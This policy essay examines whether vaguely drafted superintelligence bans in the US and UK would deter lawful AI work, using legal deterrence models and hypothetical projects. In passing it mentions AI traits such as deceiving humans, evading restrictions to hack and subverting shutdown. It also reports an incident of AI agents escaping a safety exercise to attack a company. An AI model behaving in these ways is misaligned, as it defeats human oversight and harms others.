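# Chilling Effects of a Vaguely Targeted Superintelligence Ban on Beneficial AI Work

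## The call to ban superintelligence and the worry about its reach

Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies have said they intend to build it, and a growing number of scientists and public figures want governments to forbid that. The demand has reached legislatures in the United States and the United Kingdom, where Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills. Some opponents of a ban expect China to get there first, and others think the danger is remote. A narrower objection can trouble even people who would be glad to see superintelligence stopped. It holds that nobody knows where superintelligence begins, so a ban would frighten off investors, academics and ordinary software firms whose work it was never meant to stop.

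### One sentence and two conditions

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. In its single operative sentence, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be built safely and kept under control, and "strong public buy-in". A preamble defines superintelligence as above and lists the fears behind the call, which range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

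The preamble, though, opens with "Innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity." The organizers clearly did not want to restrict such tools. In the institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (which its website now dates to March 2026), Hardin (2026) denied that the aim was to slow AI down and spoke of controllable tools for problems in health, energy and education. A ban that damaged that kind of work would contradict what its sponsors said they wanted at the launch.

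The signatories were an unusually mixed group that included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former national security advisor Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and several evangelical leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By the Future of Life Institute's count, more than 15,000 people signed on the first day. The Statement's website gives a total of 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, but a page on the institute's site shows 134,015 next to the Statement's title, so the exact total is uncertain. A US poll that the institute published with the Statement found that 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is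 safe and controllable, and only 5% were content with the status quo.

The institute had made a more exact request in March 2023, when it asked for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Although that limit was roughly clear, the letter had no impact on the industry's pace, as The Decoder noted in *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The 2025 text has no threshold, no test for recognizing a superintelligent system, and no body to decide when scientists agree or the public has bought in.

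### How a ban could hit the wrong people

The worry about reach is a chain of steps:

1. The target has no settled definition.
2. Someone planning a project in advanced AI therefore cannot tell beforehand whether a ban would cover it.
3. Guessing wrong could mean prosecution or the loss of a whole investment, while dropping the project costs only the project.
4. Cautious people therefore drop work that was never the target, and the incautious carry on.

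Every step in the chain has to hold. There is decent evidence for the first step, some of it from the ban's supporters. The institute's launch release defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the Statement uses "essentially all". A system that beat everyone at three-quarters of cognitive tasks would therefore meet the release's definition but not the Statement's. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used a third wording, AI "vastly more capable than humans". Malo Bourgon, who favors an international agreement to hold superintelligence back, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people want a crisp definition but "I don't think there's one standard". Bourgon's own definition was a system better than any human at every cognitive task, and likely better than all humans combined.

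Still, every one of these definitions sets a high bar, and a firm that sells scheduling software can easily tell that its product falls far below it. The word "development" in the Statement is harder to interpret. It could cover only the final training run, or also the training of the preceding model, or even a professor's work on better training methods. Some readers took the broadest view. On the day of the launch, Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) described a call to ban research that "could lead to" superintelligence, which went well beyond what the signatories had asked for. Three days later, Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) attacked a ban on superintelligence *research* and warned that it would stifle open, collaborative work in democratic societies. By contrast, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed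 the Statement, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

So a journalist could read a sentence as closing a field of research, while a signatory could read the same sentence as a safety rule. This is fair evidence of confusion but not of deterrence, since none of these people had money or a career that depended on the correct reading. Steps 3 and 4 are claims about behavior, and a petition that binds nobody is a poor way to test them.

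### Ball's dilemma and Krishnan's shortcut

The best-developed version of the worry comes from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by thezvi (the pen name of Zvi Mowshowitz). *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, in which thezvi collected the first round of argument over the Statement, reports that Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition, which he paraphrased as "until proven safe". "I don't understand how existing research could really proceed, in practice," he wrote.

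Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, found this surprising, since the condition looked like a concession to people like Ball. But Ball's position has a logic. A call for "never" can remain a moral declaration, while "until" implies a procedure in which somebody must decide which experiments count as proof and who may run them.

In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, Ball argued to Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, that any real ban has to be a law, and a law has to define superintelligence. He predicted that whatever definition the drafters chose would forbid many things people want. He asked listeners to imagine a system that has settled the open problems of mathematics, beats every human at coding and legal reasoning, and speeds up AI research itself. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it need be dangerous. The last of these abilities can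 already be measured. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

If regulators allowed GPT-6 but decided that GPT-7 was too frightening, Ball argued, somebody would still have to build GPT-7, or "at least big parts of it", and study it under confinement to learn whether it was safe. Under a ban, only a "specially sanctioned group" could do that, which would create a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide one, on the most powerful technology there is.

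This is a better argument than the complaint about vagueness alone, because it also applies to the obvious fix. Adding a definition would make the law clear, but the law would then forbid too much. However, Ball did not show that every definition must fail in this way. He gave one awkward example and a prediction about how legislatures behave.

The prediction has some basis. Ball suspected that many signatories had vaguer concerns than Tegmark's, and Tegmark agreed that they had signed for different reasons. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, was concerned about loss of control as a threat to national security. Others were concerned about workers becoming dependent on handouts, or about human dignity. Ball feared that if all of them helped shape the law, a regulator might block a harmless and useful model because it would eliminate jobs.

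Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House policy adviser on AI (he left in 2026, as The Jerusalem Post reported), endorsed Ball's criticism and went further, calling the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. That label misdescribes the text, since the preamble praises AI tools and the demand concerns one kind of system. It is also hard to square with Krishnan's own forecasts. As thezvi pointed out, Krishnan does not expect even human-level general AI soon, in which case a ban that kept to its target would barely affect anyone's work for years. The label makes sense only as a forecast that officials could not confine the ban to superintelligence and would end up stopping AI in general. This is the four-step chain without its middle steps. Tegmark replied to these criticisms that the vagueness was deliberate and that working out the details is a job for the people who draft the law.

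### Vague laws and broad laws

Lawyers have separate words for the things that can go wrong here, and a public park is enough to explain them.

A rule is vague if readers cannot tell whether an activity falls under it, and overbroad if it clearly covers activity its drafters had no reason to forbid. Suppose a council puts up a park sign reading "No disruptive activities." The sign is vague because visitors cannot tell whether it bans flying a kite or holding a birthday party. Now suppose the council is tired of motorcycles and puts up a sign reading "No wheels." Everybody understands this sign, but it is overbroad because it also bans prams and wheelchairs.

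A choir that used to rehearse on the lawn stays at home after the first sign goes up, although no warden would have minded the singing. This is a chilling effect, which means people give up lawful activity because they fear that someone may treat it as unlawful. Spillover is the wider term for any effect of a ban on activity it was not meant to stop. It covers both the missing choir and the pram turned away at the gate, even though the pram's owner had no doubt about the rule.

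The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. The council can bring the choir back by explaining what "disruptive" means. Explaining "No wheels" wouldn't help the pram's owner, who already understood the sign, so the council has to rewrite that rule or make an exception to it.

Critics of a superintelligence ban often confuse vagueness with excessive breadth, and they also treat a petition as though it were a statute. The October 2025 Statement is vague, but it binds nobody, so no court will have to decide what "development" means in it. Investors might still hold back because a popular petition makes a law more likely, but they would be afraid of the future law, not the petition. A vague petition can be fixed by careful drafting when somebody turns it into a bill. Once a vague text is law, people need definitions, official guidance or a way to ask in advance whether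 it covers their work. If a statute is clear but covers too much, guidance will only confirm that beneficial work is banned, so legislators have to narrow the statute or write exemptions.

Criticism of the US bill shows how easily complaints about vagueness and overbreadth blend. Reason objected that the bill doesn't define "recursive self-improvement" (AI that designs and builds better AI) and that it would outlaw systems leading labs have already built. The missing definition makes the bill vague. If Reason is right about existing systems, the bill is also overbroad, and defining the term would not by itself fix that.

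### Who would have to worry

Investors fear funding a company whose work is lawful today but whose models later improve enough to be banned. The bill that Reason criticized applies to people who fund a covered system as well as those who build it. Investors also could not estimate how long a ban would last if its end depended on "consensus" and "buy-in" that nobody had agreed how to measure.

University researchers would worry that a ban could cover any work that might contribute to superintelligence. Much academic work on AI concerns general methods, and a more efficient way to train a translation model may be a more efficient way to train any model. The worry extends beyond the industry's enthusiasts. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes the US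 bill because it "clearly goes too far".

How a ban would affect product developers depends on what they build. Tegmark's favorite examples of AI worth having are self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold far better than any human can. A system that is superhuman at one task is a long way from superhuman at essentially all of them, so the Statement's definition doesn't cover such products. The firms at risk are those that build on the most capable general-purpose models. Even a harmless tool for reviewing contracts would stop working if the model it runs on became illegal to supply.

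The ban puts safety researchers in the most awkward position, because the first condition for lifting it depends on their results. If Ball is right that they must build large parts of a dangerous system to learn how to control it, a ban without an exception for them would block the research that could end it. But Ball overstates how much research requires building such a system. In the same debate, Tegmark described work with three MIT students on a popular scheme for controlling superintelligence. Without having to build a superintelligence, they calculated that the scheme would fail 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. Still, a calculation can more easily show that a method is likely to fail than persuade a broad body of scientists that one will work. To be persuaded, they may well want experiments on something close to an actual superintelligence.

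## What the bills of 2026 would forbid

Dean Ball predicted that a ban would forbid many things people want, whatever definition of superintelligence a legislature chose. That prediction can now be checked against two texts. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. In the House of Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September, for which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted a full text in May. Both also restrict precursors, which are capabilities, resources or lines of research that could lead to superintelligence, and those provisions cause most of the trouble for people who don't want to build superintelligence.

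### How the American definition changed in three weeks

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September with a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They had not yet released the full text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. The summary defined superintelligence in two ways. A system would count if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

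The first test is very easy to meet. It is far less demanding than the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, since a system only had to match humans, and only over a broad range of tasks. A chatbot that writes, translates, codes and passes professional exams as well as a competent adult arguably qualifies. Marcus published his objection on the same day, so he was reacting to this wording, not the later text.

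The text the sponsors introduced on 23 September is narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, paraphrased its test as beating human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Matching humans no longer meets the test, and "most" has replaced "a broad range". The paraphrase doesn't include the clause about easy modification, so the drafters may have dropped that too. The alternative test now covers systems able to destroy humanity as well as those able to disempower it.

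The Future of Life Institute's launch release used the word "most," but judging whether a system beats humans at most tasks requires a list of tasks, and no agreed list exists. Translating from Finnish and translating from Estonian could count as one task or two. It is also unclear which humans the system has to beat. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the threshold for the Associated Press simply as exceeding human cognitive ability. Current models already outdo the average adult at many written tasks but still lose to the best specialists at some of them. Whether the standard is the average adult or the best specialist could determine whether the ban applies now or years from now.

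### Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

The most far-reaching prohibition concerns systems that are not superintelligent at all. According to Reason, it rests on a list of six "precursor" traits, which the bill describes as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one, and deployment includes use inside the developer's own company. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them identify five of the six:

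- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to deceive humans
- the ability to modify its own functions

The sixth may concern resistance to being switched off. In the 3 September summary, Sanders and Casar gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous capability that a new federal agency would make sure is removed, but neither Reason nor Roll Call confirms that it is on the list.

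Some of these traits are ordinary features of software. A poker program deceives humans when it bluffs, and a spam filter that retrains itself every night modifies its own functions, at least on a literal reading. Whether the bill covers such programs depends on what "could lead to" means in the definition. If it is an extra condition, a prosecutor would have to show that the poker program could lead to superintelligence, which is absurd, so the program is safe from prosecution. But the bill is then vague, because guilt depends on a forecast about the future of AI. If the drafters instead listed the six traits because they had decided that those traits could lead to superintelligence, the prosecutor only has to show that the program deceives people, and the bill is overbroad.

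Accounts differ on what happens to a system that shows one of the traits. Stan, describing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for, which suggests monitoring. But Roll Call reports that Casar himself highlighted a ban on systems with these characteristics, which matches Reason's reading of the text.

The verbs in the bills matter as much as the traits. "Fund" covers investors and grant-making foundations. "Possess" covers anyone who has downloaded an open model (one whose trained parameters others are free to copy), even if they don't know what else the model can do.

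### The pause, the penalties and the odds

Besides the two prohibitions, the bill would pause work on advanced AI. Stan reports that the sponsors' summary defines advanced AI by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that. Before starting work, a developer can check whether a model would reach this threshold, but not whether it would meet the definition of superintelligence.

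The length of the pause is much harder to predict. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. An administration that disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty. Afterward, companies could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. They would also have to submit their plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public, as Roll Call reports.

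Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders compared to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies and other organizations would face "the corporate death penalty", according to the 3 September announcement. The phrase usually means forced dissolution.

The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. Recklessness means going ahead despite a substantial risk that a reasonable person would not have taken. This extends liability only modestly in most industries, where manufacturers know roughly what their products will do, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training. A laboratory that trains a better coding assistant might find that the model is also better at hacking, and a jury would then have to decide whether the laboratory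 should have expected that.

None of this is likely to become law soon. Cappelletti thinks the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously, asked for "a more measured approach". President Trump told the UN General Assembly the week the bill was introduced that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. On the day of the Sanders-Casar launch, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat with a separate proposal, the Human Control Over AI Act, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

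### The British draft

Sobel's bill has weak prospects too. He introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP argue briefly for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without government support. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September asking him to back it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November.

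An MP can introduce a bill of this kind with little more than a title and publish the clauses later. Stan quotes Sobel's bill as prohibiting "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", which matches the opening of ControlAI's May draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The clauses discussed here come from that draft, and Sobel's final text could differ. The draft still needs corrections. For example, clause 20 sets a fine for an offense "under section 13(7)", but the offense is in section 13(9).

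ControlAI defined superintelligence by what a system could do to the state, rather than by comparison with human minds. Under clause 3, a system is superintelligent if it can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This avoids having to decide which tasks and which humans to use for a comparison. An adaptive cyberweapon that could shut down police communications might qualify even if it could do nothing else, while a program that proved every open theorem in mathematics would not qualify unless it could also overcome the authorities. Developers also have no obvious way to find out whether a model "can" defeat the intelligence services.

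There are three kinds of precursor, including resources and skills. Resources are chiefly computing power, whose suppliers would have to keep records and report. The skills are four capabilities: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technologies such as weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use it "independently", with little or no meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary could add skills with Parliament's approval, so a project that isn't covered when it starts might be covered two years later.

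Accelerants are research objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The draft names one, automated AI research, which means enabling AI systems to carry out AI research to a substantial extent and with "material autonomy". Examples include generating hypotheses, designing and testing models, and designing chips. A system has material autonomy if it shapes the goals or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each material stage.

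Clause 7 connects these precursors to the main offense, which is intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. Facilitation includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill, and any activity that counts as an accelerant. A prosecutor therefore does not have to prove that anyone wanted a superintelligence, only that they wanted a system that is better at breaking into computers.

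Clause 7(3) then removes three defenses to the charge of intentional development: that the work was meant to bring benefits "of any kind", that it followed a voluntary code of practice, and that it was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". For example, a laboratory that studies how neural networks store memories might save time by building an agent that invents and runs its own experiments. Its members could not defend themselves by showing that the agent was only a tool for studying memory.

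People who intended none of this could still be guilty of recklessness. Under clause 8, the prosecution would need to show that the activity carried a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence. It would also need to show that the accused either failed to consider that risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. The court would presume that the risk was substantial if the work had materially improved a precursor skill or was materially connected with one. The prosecution would still have to prove that the conduct was unreasonable, but developers could easily trigger the presumption. Clause 13 itself states that training a model in one ability can produce "transferable gains" in another, and a general-purpose model that improves at programming will probably improve at hacking as well.

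Clause 13 also requires the government to prescribe precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. Failing to take them establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. Taking them helps, but nothing in the draft guarantees that a developer who complies will avoid liability.

The maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment. An organization could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. On conviction, the court must order the forfeiture of relevant models, datasets, hardware and research records, and normally their destruction. Automated AI research carries the same penalties even if it has no link to an actual superintelligence. Anyone who takes part in another person's offense is also treated as committing it. To use the defense in clause 22, a junior engineer would have to prove that they did not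 intend to take part in such work, had no reasonable way of knowing about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

ControlAI did consider the risk of deterring too much. The government would have to explain to Parliament why it believes its precautions restrict no more than the threats require, and the burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk. A self-reporting scheme is meant to make people who stumble on something dangerous less afraid to report it. However, the proportionality rule applies to the precautions, not the offenses. The offenses would also take effect three months after the bill became law, while the government would have six months to set up the self-reporting scheme.

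Ball's imaginary superhuman mathematician and coder might well be legal under clause 3, but the rules on precursors would probably still make training it a crime, because a system that codes so well could break into computers and because its autonomous research is an accelerant. ControlAI's definition avoids Ball's objection, but the clauses that follow largely bring it back.

### Four projects under the two texts

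The table applies both texts to four hypothetical projects. The American verdicts rely on how Reason and Roll Call describe the traits, so an exemption elsewhere in S. 5493 could change those verdicts.

| Project | US bill | UK draft |
|---|---|---|
| A university group's agent plans and runs machine-learning experiments overnight | Clearly covered: "automate" | Clearly covered: "material autonomy" |
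| A drug-discovery company's model proposes molecules for chemists to test | Uncertain: "uplift" | Clearly outside the offenses: "independently" |
| A cyber-defense firm trains an agent to break into clients' networks and find weaknesses | Clearly covered: the hacking trait | Clearly covered: "unauthorised access" |
| A retailer adapts an open model to answer customers' questions | Uncertain: "possess" | Clearly outside the offenses: no "material improvement" in a precursor skill |

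The university group is in the worst position, even though its models may be tiny. The American trait depends on what a system does and, according to Reason, has no minimum size. A group whose software only adjusts a few training settings could argue that it automates a step and not "the process", but a group whose agent chooses its own experiments all night could not. Under the British draft, the group can avoid the accelerant offense by having a researcher approve the design before each material stage, because the agent then lacks material autonomy. A researcher would have to be available overnight to do this, which removes much of the benefit of automation. Without that approval, a doctoral student who helped build the agent could in theory face a life sentence.

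For the drug company, much depends on what counts as "uplift" in designing a chemical weapon. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous, so that chemists can avoid them, could also help someone look for poisons. Whether that is uplift depends on how much help is too much, and on whether the help is measured against what a chemist with a good library could do without the model or what an amateur could do. The company fares better under the British draft because its chemists direct the work. A robotic laboratory that designed and made compounds unattended would be a much closer case. Either way, the company might have to follow the precautions under clause 13, which apply to developers of AI systems generally.

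Both texts concern what a system can do, so the cyber-defense firm could still be covered even if its clients authorized all of its access. Software that can break into a consenting bank can also break into one that hasn't consented. The British draft also rules out the firm's best argument, that its work makes everybody safer. Clause 13 measures improvement against the system's own earlier ability, and if courts applied that test to clause 7, a firm could commit the offense by improving an agent that lagged far behind the leading models. A product that only detects intruders has neither problem.

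The cyber-defense case is debatable as an example of spillover, because the drafters put hacking on both lists out of fear of it. Axios reported that Sanders' announcement referred to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by more than a thousand OpenAI agents that had broken out of a safety exercise. Rewriting the clause would not settle whether it is overbroad, because some people believe that defenders need the same tools as attackers and others believe that no AI should have such abilities, whoever owns it.

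The retailer has done nothing that either set of drafters had in mind, and the British draft would not restrict it. Training a chatbot to explain a returns policy does not make it better at hacking, and the manipulation skill concerns seriously harmful acts, not purchases. The draft also bans deploying or operating only a superintelligence itself, so the retailer may run a model that already has precursor skills. The American bill bans possessing or deploying any system with a banned trait, so it would cover the retailer if the open model can break into a computer system, even if customers only use it to ask about products. A small enough model would clearly fall outside the ban, but most retailers cannot test whether theirs does.

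### Does the American bill outlaw today's AI?

Reason argues that the ban would cover current leading models, citing the sponsors' own description of them. In their September press release, Sanders and Casar warned that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as banned traits. If the warning is accurate, building, funding or even possessing a leading model would become illegal as soon as the ban took effect. Reason accepts that people could argue over whether the speedup that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, and it does not qualify that word.

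A court would apply the statute, not the press release, and would examine what a particular model can do rather than what a senator claimed about models in general. Defense lawyers could also argue that a system automates the process of AI research only when it runs the whole process. The argument is still strong, because the sponsors cannot easily call current AI dangerous for having these abilities and then deny that a ban on the abilities covers current AI.

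The bill's sponsors may not want to deny that it would stop the leading laboratories, because that is its purpose. Sanders told the Associated Press that "it doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'". The unintended effects would fall on the retailers, hospitals and universities that use the same models for other things.

On the day he introduced the bill, Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke enthusiastically about the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs". This is true of the pause, since work on models trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations could continue. But his answer does not address the precursor ban, which is a separate provision. Neither provision would affect a hospital's small program for reading X-rays. However, a medical team that relies on a leading general-purpose model would lose it if the model can also hack,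 even if the team's work might save many lives.

The next version could focus on this part of the bill. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the new Congress and suggested that Republicans might support it. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once. A skinny bill that borrowed the September wording would leave out the contested definition of superintelligence but keep the ban on AI that automates AI research. The sponsors say today's models can already do this.

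## How an unclear prohibition deters lawful work

Both bills of 2026 combine severe penalties with offenses whose limits are unclear. Whether this would deter lawful work depends on how people respond to legal risk, which lawyers and economists have studied since the 1970s, mostly in relation to libel, accidents and taxes. Their models support much of the critics' case, but they also show that vagueness sometimes makes people bolder and that some of the work it stops resumes later.

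### The price of a mistake

Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave American lawyers their standard account of the chilling effect, which starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. Even people who are sure that their conduct is lawful have to allow for a judge or jury wrongly deciding otherwise, and a rational person treats that risk as a reason not to act. Schauer distinguished this from "benign deterrence", where the threat of punishment stops people from doing what legislators meant to forbid.

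Freedom Forum's *Chilling Effect* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's list of fears that can deter lawful speech, from a 2023 Supreme Court case about threatening messages. Speakers may worry that they have misjudged their own words, that a court will misjudge them, and that a defense will cost money whatever the verdict. A laboratory that builds research agents would have the same worries under the British draft. Its lawyers or a jury could misread "material autonomy", and the laboratory would still have legal fees to pay if it were acquitted.

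Courts also err by acquitting guilty people. Wrongful punishment deserves special attention only where it does more damage than wrongful acquittal. Schauer thought this was true of speech, to which he attached a "transcendent value". Supporters of a superintelligence ban could reasonably think the opposite about AI, because a laboratory that escapes conviction and then builds something uncontrollable might do irreparable harm. The answer surely depends on the defendant. Wrongly acquitting a retailer with a customer-service chatbot endangers nobody, so deterring the retailer has no benefit to offset the loss. It is much less obvious that deterring a leading laboratory is a mistake.

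The decision itself comes down to a short formula. A developer should go ahead only if

*V* > *p* × *L*

where *V* is the value of the project, *p* is the developer's own estimate of the chance that a court will find a violation, and *L* is the penalty.

Suppose a lawful project is worth $10 million to a company. The company estimates a 2% chance of being held in violation, which would carry a $1 billion penalty. The expected loss is $20 million, twice the project's value, so the company drops the project. It would go ahead if the chance were below 1% or the penalty were below $500 million.

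Under ControlAI's draft, a company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $1 billion. Such a company may have hundreds of projects worth $10 million each, and any of them could expose it to the same fine, because the fine depends on the company's size rather than the project's. Small experimental projects are therefore the easiest to give up.

A start-up with $5 million in the bank cannot pay more than that, and two percent of $5 million is only $100,000. If it stood to lose only money, the start-up would go ahead with a project that a much richer company had abandoned.

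Employees of a poor company can go to prison as easily as employees of a rich one. Suppose an engineer would want $10 million before agreeing to spend ten years in prison. A 2% risk of that sentence then costs her $200,000, which is more than most projects will ever add to her pay. If ten employees run the same risk, the total is $2 million. An employer who expects to earn $10 million could in theory compensate all ten, but few employers pay staff to risk prison, and none can serve the sentence for them. The project may also stop if one essential person, such as the head of security, refuses to take part, even if the other nine are willing. The prospect of prison can therefore end projects at probabilities that would be of little concern if the penalty were only financial. The deterrent is even stronger for academics, who may gain only one published paper from a successful project.

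Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, doubts that people reason this way. He cites many experiments in which people do not weigh costs and benefits as the theory assumes, and research showing that they often don't know what the law is. He also quotes a review that found the effects of criminal deterrence to be "modest to negligible". But much of this evidence concerns ordinary offenders, and a company that pays lawyers to examine a $100 million investment is much closer to the calculating person the formula describes.

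Penney's explanation is that people unsure of the law tend to follow what they take to be the accepted norm. On that view, a professor who has read neither bill might abandon a project because colleagues have begun to think it disreputable. The chill would then spread by reputation and rumor, so a more exact definition would do less to stop it than the formula implies.

### When vagueness makes people bolder

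The developer considered so far could only go ahead with a project or give it up, but most developers can also make a project more cautious. Calfee and Craswell modeled that choice in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) and returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). A standard, such as a duty to act reasonably, is a legal command whose content a court decides case by case, after the conduct has occurred.

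In their model, people choose how much risk to take before they know how much the court will allow. More risk brings them more profit but does more harm to others. Uncertainty about the court's decision has two opposing effects. Taking less risk lowers the chance of punishment, which gives people a reason to be more careful than the law intends. But the court may turn out to be lenient, in which case the extra care was wasted, and that possibility gives them a reason to be less careful.

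With a penalty of fixed size, the result depends on a comparison made at the level of risk that would be best for society. People are too cautious if

*K* × *F*′ > *L*′

where *K* is the penalty, *F*′ is how much the probability of punishment rises with a little more risk, and *L*′ (unrelated to the *L* above) is how much additional harm that risk does. They are too careless if the inequality runs the other way.

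Suppose a laboratory can build a research agent in three versions, and legislators meant to forbid only the unsupervised one. The penalty is $200 million. Each of the last three columns gives the laboratory's estimated chance of punishment, followed by the version's value minus the expected penalty, in millions of dollars.

| Version | Value without a ban | Line roughly known | Line anybody's guess | Line roughly known, rarely enforced |
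|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every step | 40 | 1%: **38** | 20%: 0 | 0.05%: 39.9 |
| A person checks daily | 50 | 10%: 30 | 22%: 6 | 0.5%: 49 |
| Unsupervised | 60 | 60%: −60 | 24%: **12** | 3%: **54** |

The chilling effect the critics describe occurs when the laboratory knows roughly where the line is. The laboratory then has a person approve every step, giving up $10 million it could have earned lawfully with daily checks, because the extra supervision cuts its risk of punishment by nine percentage points, which saves $18 million in expected penalties.

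When nobody can tell where the legal line is, the same precaution cuts the risk by only two points. That saves $4 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the laboratory builds the unsupervised agent that the legislators wanted to stop. Rare enforcement has the same result. A vague ban therefore doesn't always deter lawful work. It does when people know roughly where the prohibition begins, can reduce their risk by staying well clear of it, and face a heavy penalty if they misjudge where it begins.

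If the penalty rises to $300 million while the legal line remains unclear, however, all three versions lose money and the laboratory's best choice is to leave the field. The legal scholar Dru Stevenson, whom Penney quotes, predicted that people who find the law unknowable will become either reclusive or careless. In this example, the same uncertainty can produce either reaction, depending on how much people stand to lose.

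Uncertainty is also costly to firms that hardly change what they do. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a firm may change its level of care only slightly in response to uncertainty, while the higher risk of an official's disapproval reduces its profits much more. This is why large companies will sometimes accept less favorable rules in return for clear ones. For a company deciding whether to enter a field, the lower profit may matter more than the level of care it would choose once there.

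In Calfee and Craswell's model, people who must pay for all the harm they cause once they are found liable can easily become too cautious, even when courts are as likely to be too lenient as too strict. The excessive caution comes from the steep penalty for a slight violation, and a dislike of risk adds to it. If the penalty instead starts at zero and grows with the harm done beyond the legal limit, uncertainty only ever makes people too careless.

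Raising penalties when offenders are hard to catch, as is traditionally advised, can backfire where the line is unclear. In the example with the roughly known line, any penalty between about $20 million and $111 million would lead the laboratory to choose daily checks, as the legislators intended. The $200 million penalty is above that range. Legislators who think an unsupervised agent could help to cause a catastrophe may still prefer the higher penalty, but they would have to accept the loss of lawful work.

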